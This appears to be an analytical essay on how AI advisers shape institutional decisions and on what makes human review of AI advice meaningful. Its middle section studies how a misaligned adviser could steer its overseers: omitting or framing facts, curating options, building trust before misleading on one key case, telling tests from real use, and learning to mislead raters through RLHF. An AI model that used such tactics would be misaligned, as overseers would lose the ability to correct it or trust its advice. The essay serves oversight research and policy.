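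Leanings add up in a similar way. Suppose 100 offices each have an adviser whose personal leaning typically moves the approval rate by 5 percentage points, up or down. If the leanings are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the average across all offices typically moves by only 5 ÷ √100, or half a point. If any two advisers' leanings have a correlation of ρ, the typical movement of the average is

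5 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ 100).

With one shared model, ρ is 1 and the average moves by the full 5 points. Human advisers also share some leanings, because they attend the same schools and read the same guidance. If ρ is 0.25, the average moves by about 2.5 points, and adding more offices would barely reduce that movement.

The correlation among real users of one model is somewhere below 1. Farrell and Shalizi point out that a language model may give very different answers to different people, depending on their exact words, their unstated assumptions or deliberate manipulation. An organisation that deploys a model can also add its own instructions or compare several models. These choices give it some of the power, but only if it knows which way the model leans.

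The provider can also change the advice in every office at once. Companies train leading models only at long intervals because training is so expensive, but they can quickly change the hidden prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't see. Suppose a model has ten million conversations a day, an update changes its advice in 1% of them, and users act differently in a fifth of those. The update would change 20,000 decisions a day. A user would get different advice in about one of every 100 conversations and couldn't recognise it, because she wouldn't know what the old version would have advised.

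No deployer has power on that scale, so the maker's claim to the power grows stronger as more organisations rely on its model. Researchers could measure the maker's power much as Hausman measured ICE's, by comparing decisions made just before and just after an update. They would need the company to publish the date of the update and the organisations to keep records of their decisions.

### AI as a social technology

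Farrell and Shalizi think it is a mistake to look for an agent in an AI model. An earlier article, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), described large models as a way for people to use information that others have accumulated. *AI as Social Technology* compares them to markets and bureaucracies, which also condense a complicated world into something people can act on. A price condenses the conditions of production into a number, and a census category condenses a household into a box on a form. None of these systems has intentions, although people have often talked as if markets and bureaucracies did.

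Every such summary leaves something out, and the omission can benefit one group at another's expense. Farrell and Shalizi's example comes from nineteenth-century Chicago, where traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners, who bought from farmers, learned to mix good grain with poorer grain until the blend just qualified for a more valuable grade. The farmers felt cheated, but they struggled to organise against a technical system whose unfairness was hard to explain. The elevator owners gained power over the farmers from the grades, though it would be odd to say that the grades themselves had that power.

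Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues could accept most of this, because they don't claim that AI has intentions either. But they compare AI to a company, which others can bargain with and hold to account, while Farrell and Shalizi compare it to the rules and categories through which institutions work. The second comparison fits ICE's tool better, because treating the tool as a party in its own right would have drawn attention away from the people who kept rewriting it.

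Farrell and Shalizi offer a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using language models will be harder to control than critics fear or supporters hope. Nobody knows exactly how a language model condenses its inputs, so whoever runs one will find it hard to steer with any precision.

### Patterns that nobody chose

That opacity makes it hard to credit all the power to people. ICE chose to stop recommending release, knew what would follow and could have reversed the decision. But some patterns in advice arise without anyone deliberately choosing them. Evans and Koulish found that ICE's software wrongly classed people with certain immigration charges related to domestic violence as subject to mandatory detention, although Congress had left those charges out of the law requiring it. These people were told in their paperwork that an immigration judge could not review their detention, when one could.

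Nothing suggests that anyone at ICE wanted this error. It is still reasonable to hold the agency responsible, because it could have found the error by comparing its rules with the statute and had the authority to correct the rules. People can be responsible for a pattern they never chose if they could have foreseen it or can trace it.

A language model may produce patterns that fail all three conditions. Suppose a model gives caseworkers slightly stricter advice about applicants who write in short sentences. Nobody at the company intended this, nobody tested for it, and each caseworker sees only a plausible reason for doubting one applicant. Dahl's M for the advice could be substantial, but no person is using the power. The Chicago elevator owners understood how mixing the grades made them money, whereas here nobody may know that there is a pattern to exploit or correct.

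One can call this the system's own power, in the limited sense that the effect is real and no person directs it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues connect such cases to a "responsibility gap", in which something makes a decision but nobody is fully responsible for it. The gap can close, because once the company or an agency measures the pattern and leaves it in place, the pattern becomes its choice. An agency that could easily have tested for the pattern but never did also has little excuse.

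A language model is harder to test than ICE's tool, where reading the rules was enough to find the mistake. Publishing the model's billions of numerical settings would not reveal a bias against short sentences. Someone would have to suspect the bias, give the model pairs of applications that differ only in sentence length, and compare the advice.

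## Could an AI adviser with aims of its own steer the people who oversee it?

A misaligned adviser is an AI whose advice serves aims other than those of the people it advises. Those aims could come from flaws in its training, or a company could write them into its hidden prompt. The danger is greatest when the people who take the advice also oversee the adviser, because its answers may then influence whether they correct it, give it more work or switch it off.

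### An AI that only answers questions

Some researchers hoped to make a very capable AI safe by letting it only answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed this idea in *Thinking Inside the Box* and called such a system an Oracle AI. They concluded that an Oracle might be safer than an AI that can act freely, but could still be dangerous.

An answer is useful only if it can change what somebody does, so a useful Oracle always has some influence. An engineer who asks it for a bridge design and then builds the bridge has carried out its plan. Limiting the Oracle to yes-or-no answers makes it harder for it to pass on a harmful plan, but its answer to "Is this project safe?" still determines whether the project goes ahead if the person asking always follows the answer.

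Even an Oracle trained only to predict correctly could steer people. Suppose a newspaper regularly asks one how likely a bank run is and prints the answer. An answer of 1% keeps the bank's customers calm, while 99% makes them panic and withdraw their savings, so either prediction looks accurate. Training that rewards only accuracy therefore doesn't favor the harmless answer.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a design similar to the Oracle in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals to pursue in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would account for their own uncertainty. If the design worked, it would remove the adviser's motive for steering people. It would not stop people from deferring to it too much. They could still decide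 cases based on a wrong theory, and whoever chose the questions would gain influence.

### Steering a reviewer who reasons perfectly

A misaligned adviser can steer even a reviewer who reasons without error. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge, and the same arithmetic applies to a reviewer who approves projects.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 projects are safe. The reviewer knows this proportion but can't tell which projects are safe. She gains one point for approving a safe project and loses one for approving an unsafe one, so she approves a project only if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. The adviser can tell which projects are safe, but it aims to get as many projects approved as possible.

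| What the adviser recommends | Recommended | Safe among them | She approves | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Every safe project | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Every safe project and 3 in 7 unsafe ones | 60 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Every project | 100 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, a recommended project is exactly 50% likely to be safe, so approving it is rational. (If she hesitated at exactly 50%, the adviser could recommend slightly fewer unsafe projects.) She follows every recommendation, and Dahl's M is 0.6 because she would have approved nothing without the advice. Although she makes no mistake, her score is zero, the same as without an adviser, because the adviser uses its knowledge entirely for its own aim.

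The largest share of projects the adviser can get approved is the share that are safe divided by the probability of safety the reviewer demands. Here that is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%. If she demanded 75%, the limit would be 40%, and only ten of the 40 approved projects would be unsafe. A stricter reviewer is therefore harder to exploit, even if she is no better at spotting unsafe projects.

This result assumes that the reviewer knows the adviser's reporting rule and that the adviser is bound to follow it. A human adviser can hardly prove that he follows a fixed rule, but software comes closer because an auditor can run it on thousands of old cases and count how many unsafe projects it recommends. The count is useful only if the software behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, write that it has become more common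 for models to distinguish tests from real use.

### When the adviser can say anything

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies an adviser that is not bound to any rule. In the example above, such an adviser would recommend every project if the reviewer trusted its recommendations. The reviewer knows this, so she ignores them and approves nothing. The adviser would do better if it could commit to a rule.

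An AI adviser can convey some information if its interests are close enough to those of the person it advises. Suppose a caseworker must estimate a risk from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely at first. The adviser knows the true figure, but an estimate 10 points too high would best serve its aims. If she believed its exact figures, it would add 10 to each of them. She would then learn to subtract 10, and it would have a reason to add more, so its exact figures can't stay credible.

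At most, the adviser can credibly tell her whether the risk is above or below 30. She then estimates 15 if the answer is "low" and 65 if it is "high", the middle of each range. When the true risk is exactly 30, the adviser would like her to estimate 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so the two answers suit it equally well. Below 30 it does better by saying "low", and above 30 by saying "high". It could convey up to seven grades of risk if its preferred estimate were only 1 point above the true risk, but nothing if the gap were 25 points or more.

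In both models, the reviewer is protected because she knows the adviser's aims. If she wrongly believes that an unbound adviser recommends only safe projects, it can get unsafe ones approved too, at least until she notices that it recommends far more than 30 in 100.

### Omission, framing, options and trust

A real adviser can also steer a decision with more than a single figure or recommendation. Suppose a manager must decide whether an AI fraud-detection system should keep its access to customers' payment records, and she asks an AI adviser for a briefing. The adviser could leave out an incident in which the system exposed some of those records. Every sentence in the briefing might still be true, as in an asylum summary that omits one fact from the applicant's interview.

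The adviser could include the incident but frame the facts favourably. "The system stops 98% of fraud" and "the system misses 40 frauds a month" can describe the same record. It could also choose which options to present. If it lists only full access, wider access and an immediate shutdown, the manager will probably choose full access. She may never consider limiting access to recent payments, which she would have preferred.

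*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) distinguishes beneficial persuasion from potentially harmful manipulation and studies both in financial and emotional decisions. The distinction is hard to apply to a single briefing because even a loyal adviser has to leave things out, choose its words and narrow the options. The manager therefore can't recognise a disloyal adviser from those techniques alone.

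An adviser could also earn trust on easy cases, then use that trust to mislead people when it matters. Suppose it gives sound advice in 9,995 of 10,000 cases a year and misleads people in the other five, for an accuracy of 99.95%. Auditors who check 100 cases at random have only about a 5% chance of finding any of the five. They would do better to concentrate on the cases where a wrong decision would do the most harm, if they can identify them.

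### Earning trust and spending it

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much an adviser's record affects its ability to mislead people. Participants answered 30 hard reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to give false information. The chatbot was either right in all of the first four discussions or wrong in all four.

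In one of the experiments, with 420 students, some received a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often it persuaded students in conversation to abandon the right answer.

| | Right four times before | Wrong four times before |
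|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Students who never learned the correct answers were about as likely to follow a chatbot that had always been wrong as one that had always been right. The difference between 48% and 38% could easily be chance. Feedback protected students against the chatbot that was always wrong, but it made them more vulnerable to the one that had been right until then, because it confirmed a good record just before the chatbot misled them. An office that regularly checks the advice it gets can therefore become more vulnerable to an adviser that misleads it only once.

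An AI adviser may need little time to earn this trust. In the first discussion of another experiment, AI persuaders won over more than 83% of the people who disagreed with them, compared with 50% for human persuaders. To compare the first and last discussions fairly, Jones and colleagues looked at those in which the persuader was equally likely to be right or wrong. In these, a good record raised the AI's success rate from 74% in the first discussion to 90% in the last, but made almost no difference for human persuaders.

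People who noticed that the chatbot was often wrong still couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or had been told to argue for wrong answers. On a scale from 1 to 7, students who had dealt with a chatbot that was always wrong in the early discussions, and had learned the correct answers, gave "made errors" an average of 5.7 and "intentionally instructed to argue for an incorrect answer" 5.9. The difference matters to an overseer because better data may fix an adviser's errors but could make a misaligned adviser more effective.

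These figures probably overstate how easily an adviser could mislead an official. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people usually find difficult, and they told participants not to look anything up. An official can often check the file or ask a colleague.

### Training that rewards approval

An adviser could become misleading without anyone instructing it to. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly. Raters can reward only what they notice, so they may rate a wrong answer that looks right as highly as a right one. Training may then teach the model to give answers that look right, whether or not they are.

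Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that training models on human feedback made evaluators more likely to approve the models' wrong answers. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After training, approval of wrong answers about the text rose from 41% to 65% in one version and from 47% to 70% in another, while approval of wrong programs rose from 30% to 48%. Correctness barely improved. The trained models selected or invented evidence more convincingly, and their faulty programs tended to pass the simple tests that evaluators wrote.

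Later work has cast doubt on these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code. They argue that the bugs made the training setup unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

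The increases Wen and colleagues report are therefore poor evidence of what ordinary training does. Training still rewards answers for looking right wherever raters can't fully check them. How strongly this affects a model depends on how often raters are fooled and what else developers reward.

### From opinions to decisions that people check

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can be more persuasive than skilled people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, had researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had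 beaten them narrowed the gap only slightly.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one.

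People could hardly tell which claims were false, which is the more worrying finding for oversight. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Whether people thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how often it made inaccurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that misaligned AI systems could use persuasion to influence the people who audit them.

A sceptic can fairly object that changing an opinion about a policy is easier than getting an official to approve something she can check. These participants had no file that could show their first opinion was right, and they faced no consequences for a wrong decision. In a further experiment with real money, people gave about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity when AI tried to persuade them than when professional canvassers did. But donating pennies to a well-known charity is still very different from making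 a decision that an official must defend.

The effects on opinion also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading offers some protection in an election campaign, where people vote long after they hear an argument. It offers less against a misaligned adviser, which needs to persuade the official only until she signs and can try again with the next case.

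### Rival advisers

If one adviser leaves something out, another with opposing interests has a reason to mention it. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) analysed this in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, assuming that advisers can withhold facts but can't fake them. A reviewer who knows that an adviser has a safety test result can treat silence as bad news. An adviser with a good result will then show it, and so will one with a middling result, because the reviewer would otherwise assume the worst.

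This reasoning fails if she doesn't know the test happened. A rival can then help by telling her about it. She doesn't need to be especially shrewd, as long as the rivals together know all the relevant facts and each fact helps one of them.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared one AI adviser with two. Human judges had to choose between two answers to a question about a story they couldn't read. They were right 60% of the time with no help. They were right 78% of the time with a single AI that had read the story and argued for one of the answers, although it argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. They were right 88% of the time when two AIs argued for opposite answers.

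When another language model acted as judge, a more persuasive single adviser made the judge less accurate, but more persuasive competing advisers made it more accurate. An office that relies on one adviser may therefore be worse off with a more persuasive one, even if that adviser knows just as much about the subject.

Unlike many reviewers, the judges had software that marked which quotations really came from the story, and the researchers told them to trust only those. Khan and colleagues expect that without this check, the AI defending the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right. They also caution that the models they used already tended to be honest, so debate might work less well with deceptive ones.

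Two AI advisers are poor checks on each other if they share a flaw. Suppose each omits a certain kind of fact in 20% of cases. If their omissions are unrelated, both omit it in only 4% of cases, but if half of each adviser's omissions come from a shared flaw, both omit it in about 11%. An agency that asks two versions of the same model to argue against each other may therefore get opposite conclusions that both leave out the same fact.

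An AI judge could compare the advisers more cheaply than a person, but it may also be easy to mislead. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) had six recent models choose software fixes, find bargains and avoid dangerous websites. Advice from an AI adviser with malicious instructions lowered the models' success rate by about 41 percentage points on average. When asked to rate the advised actions, the models usually rated harmful ones below helpful ones, so they were partly able to recognise bad advice but followed it anyway. The exact figures are uncertain because the study used only 24 tasks.

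### Advice that anticipates a second opinion

A strategic adviser can also adjust its advice if it expects the reviewer to ask somebody else. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models a person who averages her own estimate with whatever advice she receives, giving more weight to sources she trusts more. The adviser chooses the figure it gives her so as to bring her final estimate to a target.

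A second opinion doesn't protect a caseworker from an adviser that can predict it. Suppose she thinks a risk is 30, and the adviser wants her to settle on 50. If she gives its advice the same weight as her own view, it needs to recommend 70, because the average of 30 and 70 is 50. If the adviser knows she will also ask a chatbot that will answer 30, and she weighs all three equally, it needs to recommend 90, because the average of 30, 90 and 30 is also 50.

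If there is only an even chance that she will ask the chatbot, the adviser can't hit its target in both cases. Its best choice is about 76, which leads her to about 53 if she doesn't ask and 45 if she does. Either way, she still moves at least most of the way from 30 to 50.

In the model, the caseworker takes exaggerated advice at face value, but a real one might become suspicious of a 90. The same adjustment can help her when the chatbot is wrong. If the true risk is 50, an adviser that says 90 then brings her closer to the truth. In a small forecasting experiment, Liu and Sinchaisri found that advice adjusted to offset a chatbot's errors made people's final forecasts more accurate on average.

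### Bad outcomes and hidden aims

Bad outcomes can eventually expose bad advice. In the project example, half of the approved projects are unsafe, and the reviewer would probably notice once they began to fail. But if she approves 100 projects a month and failures take two years to appear, she will have approved 2,400 before the first one fails. An adviser that aims to block projects is harder to catch, because nobody finds out whether a blocked project, like a detained defendant, would have caused harm. An adviser that misleads her once, on a decision she can't reverse, may not need to avoid detection afterwards.

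Whether today's AI assistants have stable aims of their own is contested. In most experiments on persuasion, researchers told the models what to argue, so the results show what an AI adviser could do if it had aims of its own. Farrell and Shalizi's doubts about looking for an agent in an AI model apply here too. If a model's answers vary greatly with the wording of the question, it could not easily pursue one aim across many conversations.

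Some kinds of steering require a more stable aim than others. A model that consistently plays down the risks of AI systems could affect many decisions about oversight without a plan or any memory of earlier conversations. A model that earns trust in order to exploit it later would need a more stable aim, because it would have to recognise the case that matters, behave well until it arrives and then behave differently. Being able to tell tests from real use would help, but that ability is not evidence of an aim.

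The aim may also belong to a person or company. A company that sells an adviser could instruct it to favour the company's other products, and the effect on a reviewer would be the same as if the model had developed that preference in training. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that companies that build persuasive AI could gain influence by choosing which positions their models argue for. A regulator would have good reason to examine a model's instructions even if the model had no aims of its own.

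### Losing influence without a schemer

People could also lose influence to AI without any adviser trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on people taking part. A government needs people to pay taxes and staff its offices, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and formal controls such as voting may also weaken.

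Advice could weaken oversight even if all of it were honest. Suppose a ministry uses AI to summarise the public's complaints, then to draft its policies, and finally to assess whether the policies worked. Each step could save money and improve the work. But the ministry would need fewer staff who hear complaints directly, and they are the people most likely to notice if the summaries, drafts and assessments all neglected the same problem. A search for a misaligned adviser would find nothing, because nobody would have deceived the minister.

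Kulveit and colleagues argue about where current incentives could lead and do not measure how much influence people have already lost. They assume that institutions will not deliberately preserve human influence once it stops being useful to them, but some institutions exist partly to do that. Poland's audit office and constitutional court acted against the job centres' profiling system, although counsellors almost never overrode it. Staff at the audit office and the court didn't depend on the system. An audit office that relied on the same AI adviser as the ministry it audited would find it harder to act against that adviser.

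## What makes human review more than a formality?

A measure improves human review if it makes reviewers reject more of the wrong advice without also rejecting more of the correct advice. This is hard because most systems are right far more often than they are wrong. If reviewers reject even slightly more of the correct advice, their new mistakes can outnumber the additional errors they catch.

### Why a target for overrides fails

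An agency worried about rubber-stamping might order staff to override at least 10% of recommendations. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 50 are wrong. A clerk who rejects every tenth one unread meets the target. She overturns about five wrong recommendations and 95 correct ones, so the office ends up with about 140 errors instead of 50. Her colleague studies the files, catches 40 of the 50 errors and wrongly overturns ten correct recommendations. He leaves only 20 errors, but he misses the target because his override rate is 5%.

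The best override rate depends on how often the system is wrong, which the agency usually doesn't know and which can change with the next update. A ceiling on overrides has the same problem. Virginia's 15% guideline would discourage officers from overriding a tool that suddenly began getting a third of cases wrong.

Override rates are still useful as a warning sign. If a team's rate falls from 8% to 1% in the month its caseload doubles, its manager should look at some files. But she can't tell from the rate whether the overrides were any good, and some reviewers, like most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges, do worse than the system they override.

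### Making people think before they accept

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides most measures against overreliance into those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. The first group includes "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt a quick decision so that the person has to think about it.

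*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs with 199 online participants. Each participant saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the questions it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. One forcing design required participants to answer before they saw the suggestion and then let them revise their answer. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

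When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, participants followed it 64% of the time with an immediate explanation and 48% with a forcing design. The table shows how often they picked the right ingredient to remove. The middle column is calculated from the other two.

| | AI was wrong | AI was right | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| AI with immediate explanation | 8% | 72% | 56% |
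| AI with a forcing design | 27% | 67% | 57% |

Forcing people to think helped them a good deal when the AI was wrong, though they still did much worse than people without AI. It also seems to have lowered their accuracy by about 5 percentage points when the AI was right. That drop may be due to chance, but if it is real, forcing people to think improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong in more than about 21% of cases. If the AI were wrong in 5% of cases, overall accuracy would rise by about 1 point because people would reject more wrong advice, and fall by almost 5 points because they would also reject more correct advice.

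The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no evidence that answering first works better than waiting. But answering first leaves a record that an agency can use to calculate the switch rate.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among people low in "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

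Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped people high in this trait more, but the difference depended on the measure. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11% in the high group, and from 3% to 6% in the low group. For the ingredient alone, both groups improved by similar amounts. In a loan-approval task, Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between people high and low in the trait. Given these results, an agency would have little basis for choosing its reviewers by such a questionnaire.

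A system can also ask people questions about its advice instead of delaying it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft. Three of the tasks contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

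Ghosh and colleagues found that people who examined assumptions accepted faulty work least often and those who considered "what if" questions accepted it most often, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group without questions. These results only weakly support such prompts, but they suggest that agencies shouldn't choose prompts by popularity, since participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful.

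### Evidence without a recommendation, and explanations that people can check

A system could also present evidence without its conclusion. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that existing forcing designs don't go far enough because their explanations still concern only the machine's preferred decision. It proposes "hypothesis-driven" support, which would help people examine the options they are considering. A caseworker who suspects that a claim is genuine could then see the evidence for and against that view. She would have no recommendation to copy, but whoever selected the evidence could still influence her, as can happen when an asylum summary leaves out a fact.

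Ordinary explanations of the AI's advice are a less promising remedy. In their review *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2026) conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve their accuracy or reduce automation bias. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

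*AI Watchdog* reports five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected short texts, all with an AI's suggestions. People who got a full explanation relied least on wrong suggestions, followed by those who got a partial one meant to make them work out the rest, and then those who got none.

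A path or a spelling correction is fairly easy to check once someone points it out, but a radiologist who reads that a shadow "appears benign" still has to interpret the image herself to check that. An insurer's software could make checking easier by linking its claim that a patient never tried physiotherapy to the pages it used from the patient's file.

### Warnings, and errors that outlast the advice

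The most obvious way to make people more careful is to tell them that the system makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in three experiments on an invented disease. Participants decided whether tissue samples showed the disease by judging which of two colours of cell was more common. The AI was consistently wrong about one kind of sample, which made up a sixth of the total. After 60 samples, the researchers switched off the AI and participants classified 25 more without it.

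Many participants kept making the AI's mistake. The table shows how often the 243 participants in the third experiment misjudged the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| | AI on | AI off afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI, with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| AI, without a warning | 35% | 24% |
| Never had AI | 4% | 6% |

The warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute conclude that it reduced the carry-over afterwards, because the unwarned group still did significantly worse than people who had never had AI, while the warned group no longer did. However, the difference between the warned and unwarned groups, 15% against 24%, was not significant, so the evidence for a reduced carry-over is only suggestive.

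Warnings had worked better in the first two experiments. In the first, people who learned that 20% of recommendations were wrong made this mistake 13% of the time while the AI was on, compared with 29% of people who learned nothing about its accuracy. People who read the same fact worded as 80% of recommendations being correct made the mistake 20% of the time, though the difference between 13% and 20% could be chance.

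The people who learned nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate quite well, at 22%, but still followed it more than the others did. A reviewer who knows how often a system fails still doesn't know which recommendations to reject. More specific training might help. Staff who learn that a loan model was trained on data from too few people with irregular incomes know which applications to check more closely, which they couldn't learn from general advice to be careful. These experiments did not test this kind of training, because none of the warnings identified which samples the AI got wrong. Such training covers only the errors someone has already found, and staff may become less careful about the rest.

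The carry-over also makes it less useful for reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice. A caseworker who has used a system for two years may repeat its mistake in the opinion she records.

### Testing reviewers with known answers

An agency can measure reviewers' vigilance directly by slipping in cases whose right answer it already knows. Airport security similarly projects images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage to see whether screeners notice. The agency would need some test cases with wrong advice and some with right advice, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every wrong recommendation and make mistakes only when the advice was right.

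Suppose a reviewer handles 100 cases a day, and four of them are tests, two with wrong advice and two with right advice. In 20 working days she completes 40 tests of each kind. If she rejects 24 of the wrong recommendations and four of the right ones, her rejection rates are 60% and 10%, and the 50-point gap measures how well she tells wrong advice from right. These estimates are rough, since 24 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 75%. The agency therefore should not rank its staff on a month's results.

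Testing reviewers with planted errors could also help keep them alert, because people check less when a system is almost never wrong. But the test cases have to look real, and the agency has to remove them before anyone acts on them. The planted errors should also resemble the system's own, because a reviewer who reliably spots a missing date may still miss a plausible misreading of the law.

Asking reviewers how carefully they think is easier but less reliable. Fischer and Schraffenberger point out in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?* that there is no simple way to assess mental engagement, and they propose developing a questionnaire that reviewers would fill in about themselves. This could reveal boredom or overload, but the clinicians who denied that AI had misled them would probably have given themselves good scores.

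### Reflection machines and defeaters

Jovchevski and colleagues recommend two designs that they have not tested. A "reflection machine" asks the reviewer questions about a recommendation, such as what else could explain a patient's symptoms or whether the patient is unusual. A "defeater" gives the reviewer a reason to doubt the recommendation. One kind casts doubt on the data behind it, for example by warning that the data include few similar patients. The other kind offers evidence for a different conclusion. If the system diagnoses condition A, it might display the laboratory results that fit condition B better.

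Jovchevski and colleagues think people are less likely to defer to a reflection machine than to an ordinary adviser, because it asks questions instead of supplying answers. That is plausible, but a question can also steer someone. For example, a doctor who is asked about a patient's age may not think about the patient's medication.

Two trials come close to testing these ideas. Ghosh and colleagues tried questions that resemble a simple reflection machine and found no clear benefit. In the other trial, traffic-light ratings, which resemble a defeater of the first kind, improved physicians' diagnoses. A defeater of the second kind works like a rival adviser, so it helps little if it has the same blind spots as the first system.

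Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that both designs take too long for decisions that people must make in seconds. They also worry that staff will come to treat the questions as a routine, or be overloaded by too many defeaters. Doctors' habit of clicking past drug alerts shows how easily this could happen.

### What the extra effort costs

A 30-second wait on each of 100 cases takes 50 minutes of a reviewer's day. If a manager adds the wait without reducing the reviewer's caseload, the reviewer may have less time to check each case.

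Users may also resist designs that reduce overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues report that participants gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. On average, participants found the forcing designs more complex than ordinary explanations, but they were almost as willing to use them often (3.6 versus 3.8 on a five-point scale). In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, one interviewee expects professionals in medicine or law to tolerate the extra mental effort more readily than consumers, who typically abandon systems that demand it.

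The loss of accuracy is harder to avoid. If the system is more accurate than its reviewers, thinking more independently can lead them to override it wrongly more often. An agency could therefore reserve the extra steps for cases where the system is known to be weak or where a mistake would do the most harm.

Little is known about how well any of this works over years of real use. Buçinca and colleagues' participants took 15 minutes on average, and Vicente and Matute's online participants took about 14. Nobody's benefits or freedom depended on their answers. A reviewer who handles thousands of cases may start clicking through a prompt that once made her think.

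### Changing the office around the reviewer

Better screen design won't help a reviewer whose employer punishes her for disagreeing with the AI. The evidence on institutional measures is weaker than the evidence on design, because it comes mostly from comparing offices that differ in many ways. For instance, Allegheny County's screeners rejected far more recommendations than Poland's counsellors, but they also had different training, records and software. The case for the following measures is therefore based more on reasoning than on trials.

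An agency can start by making it as much work to accept a recommendation as to reject it. If it asks staff for a written reason only when they reject a recommendation, it could instead ask for one in a random one in 20 cases, whatever they decided. Staff would write fewer explanations, and the agency would learn why they accept advice.

The quality of human review also depends on what staff are held accountable for. Jovchevski and colleagues cite experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which accountability reduced both commission and omission errors, but only when people were accountable for their overall performance or for accuracy. Cigna's scorecards, by contrast, showed doctors how fast they had cleared their cases.

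Staff also need protection when a reasonable override turns out badly, or fear of blame may lead them to follow advice they doubt. An agency could judge wrongly overriding advice and wrongly following it by what the person knew at the time, and penalise both mistakes equally. It should protect only overrides with a stated reason, because protecting all of them would also cover a clerk who arbitrarily overrides the advice on every tenth file.

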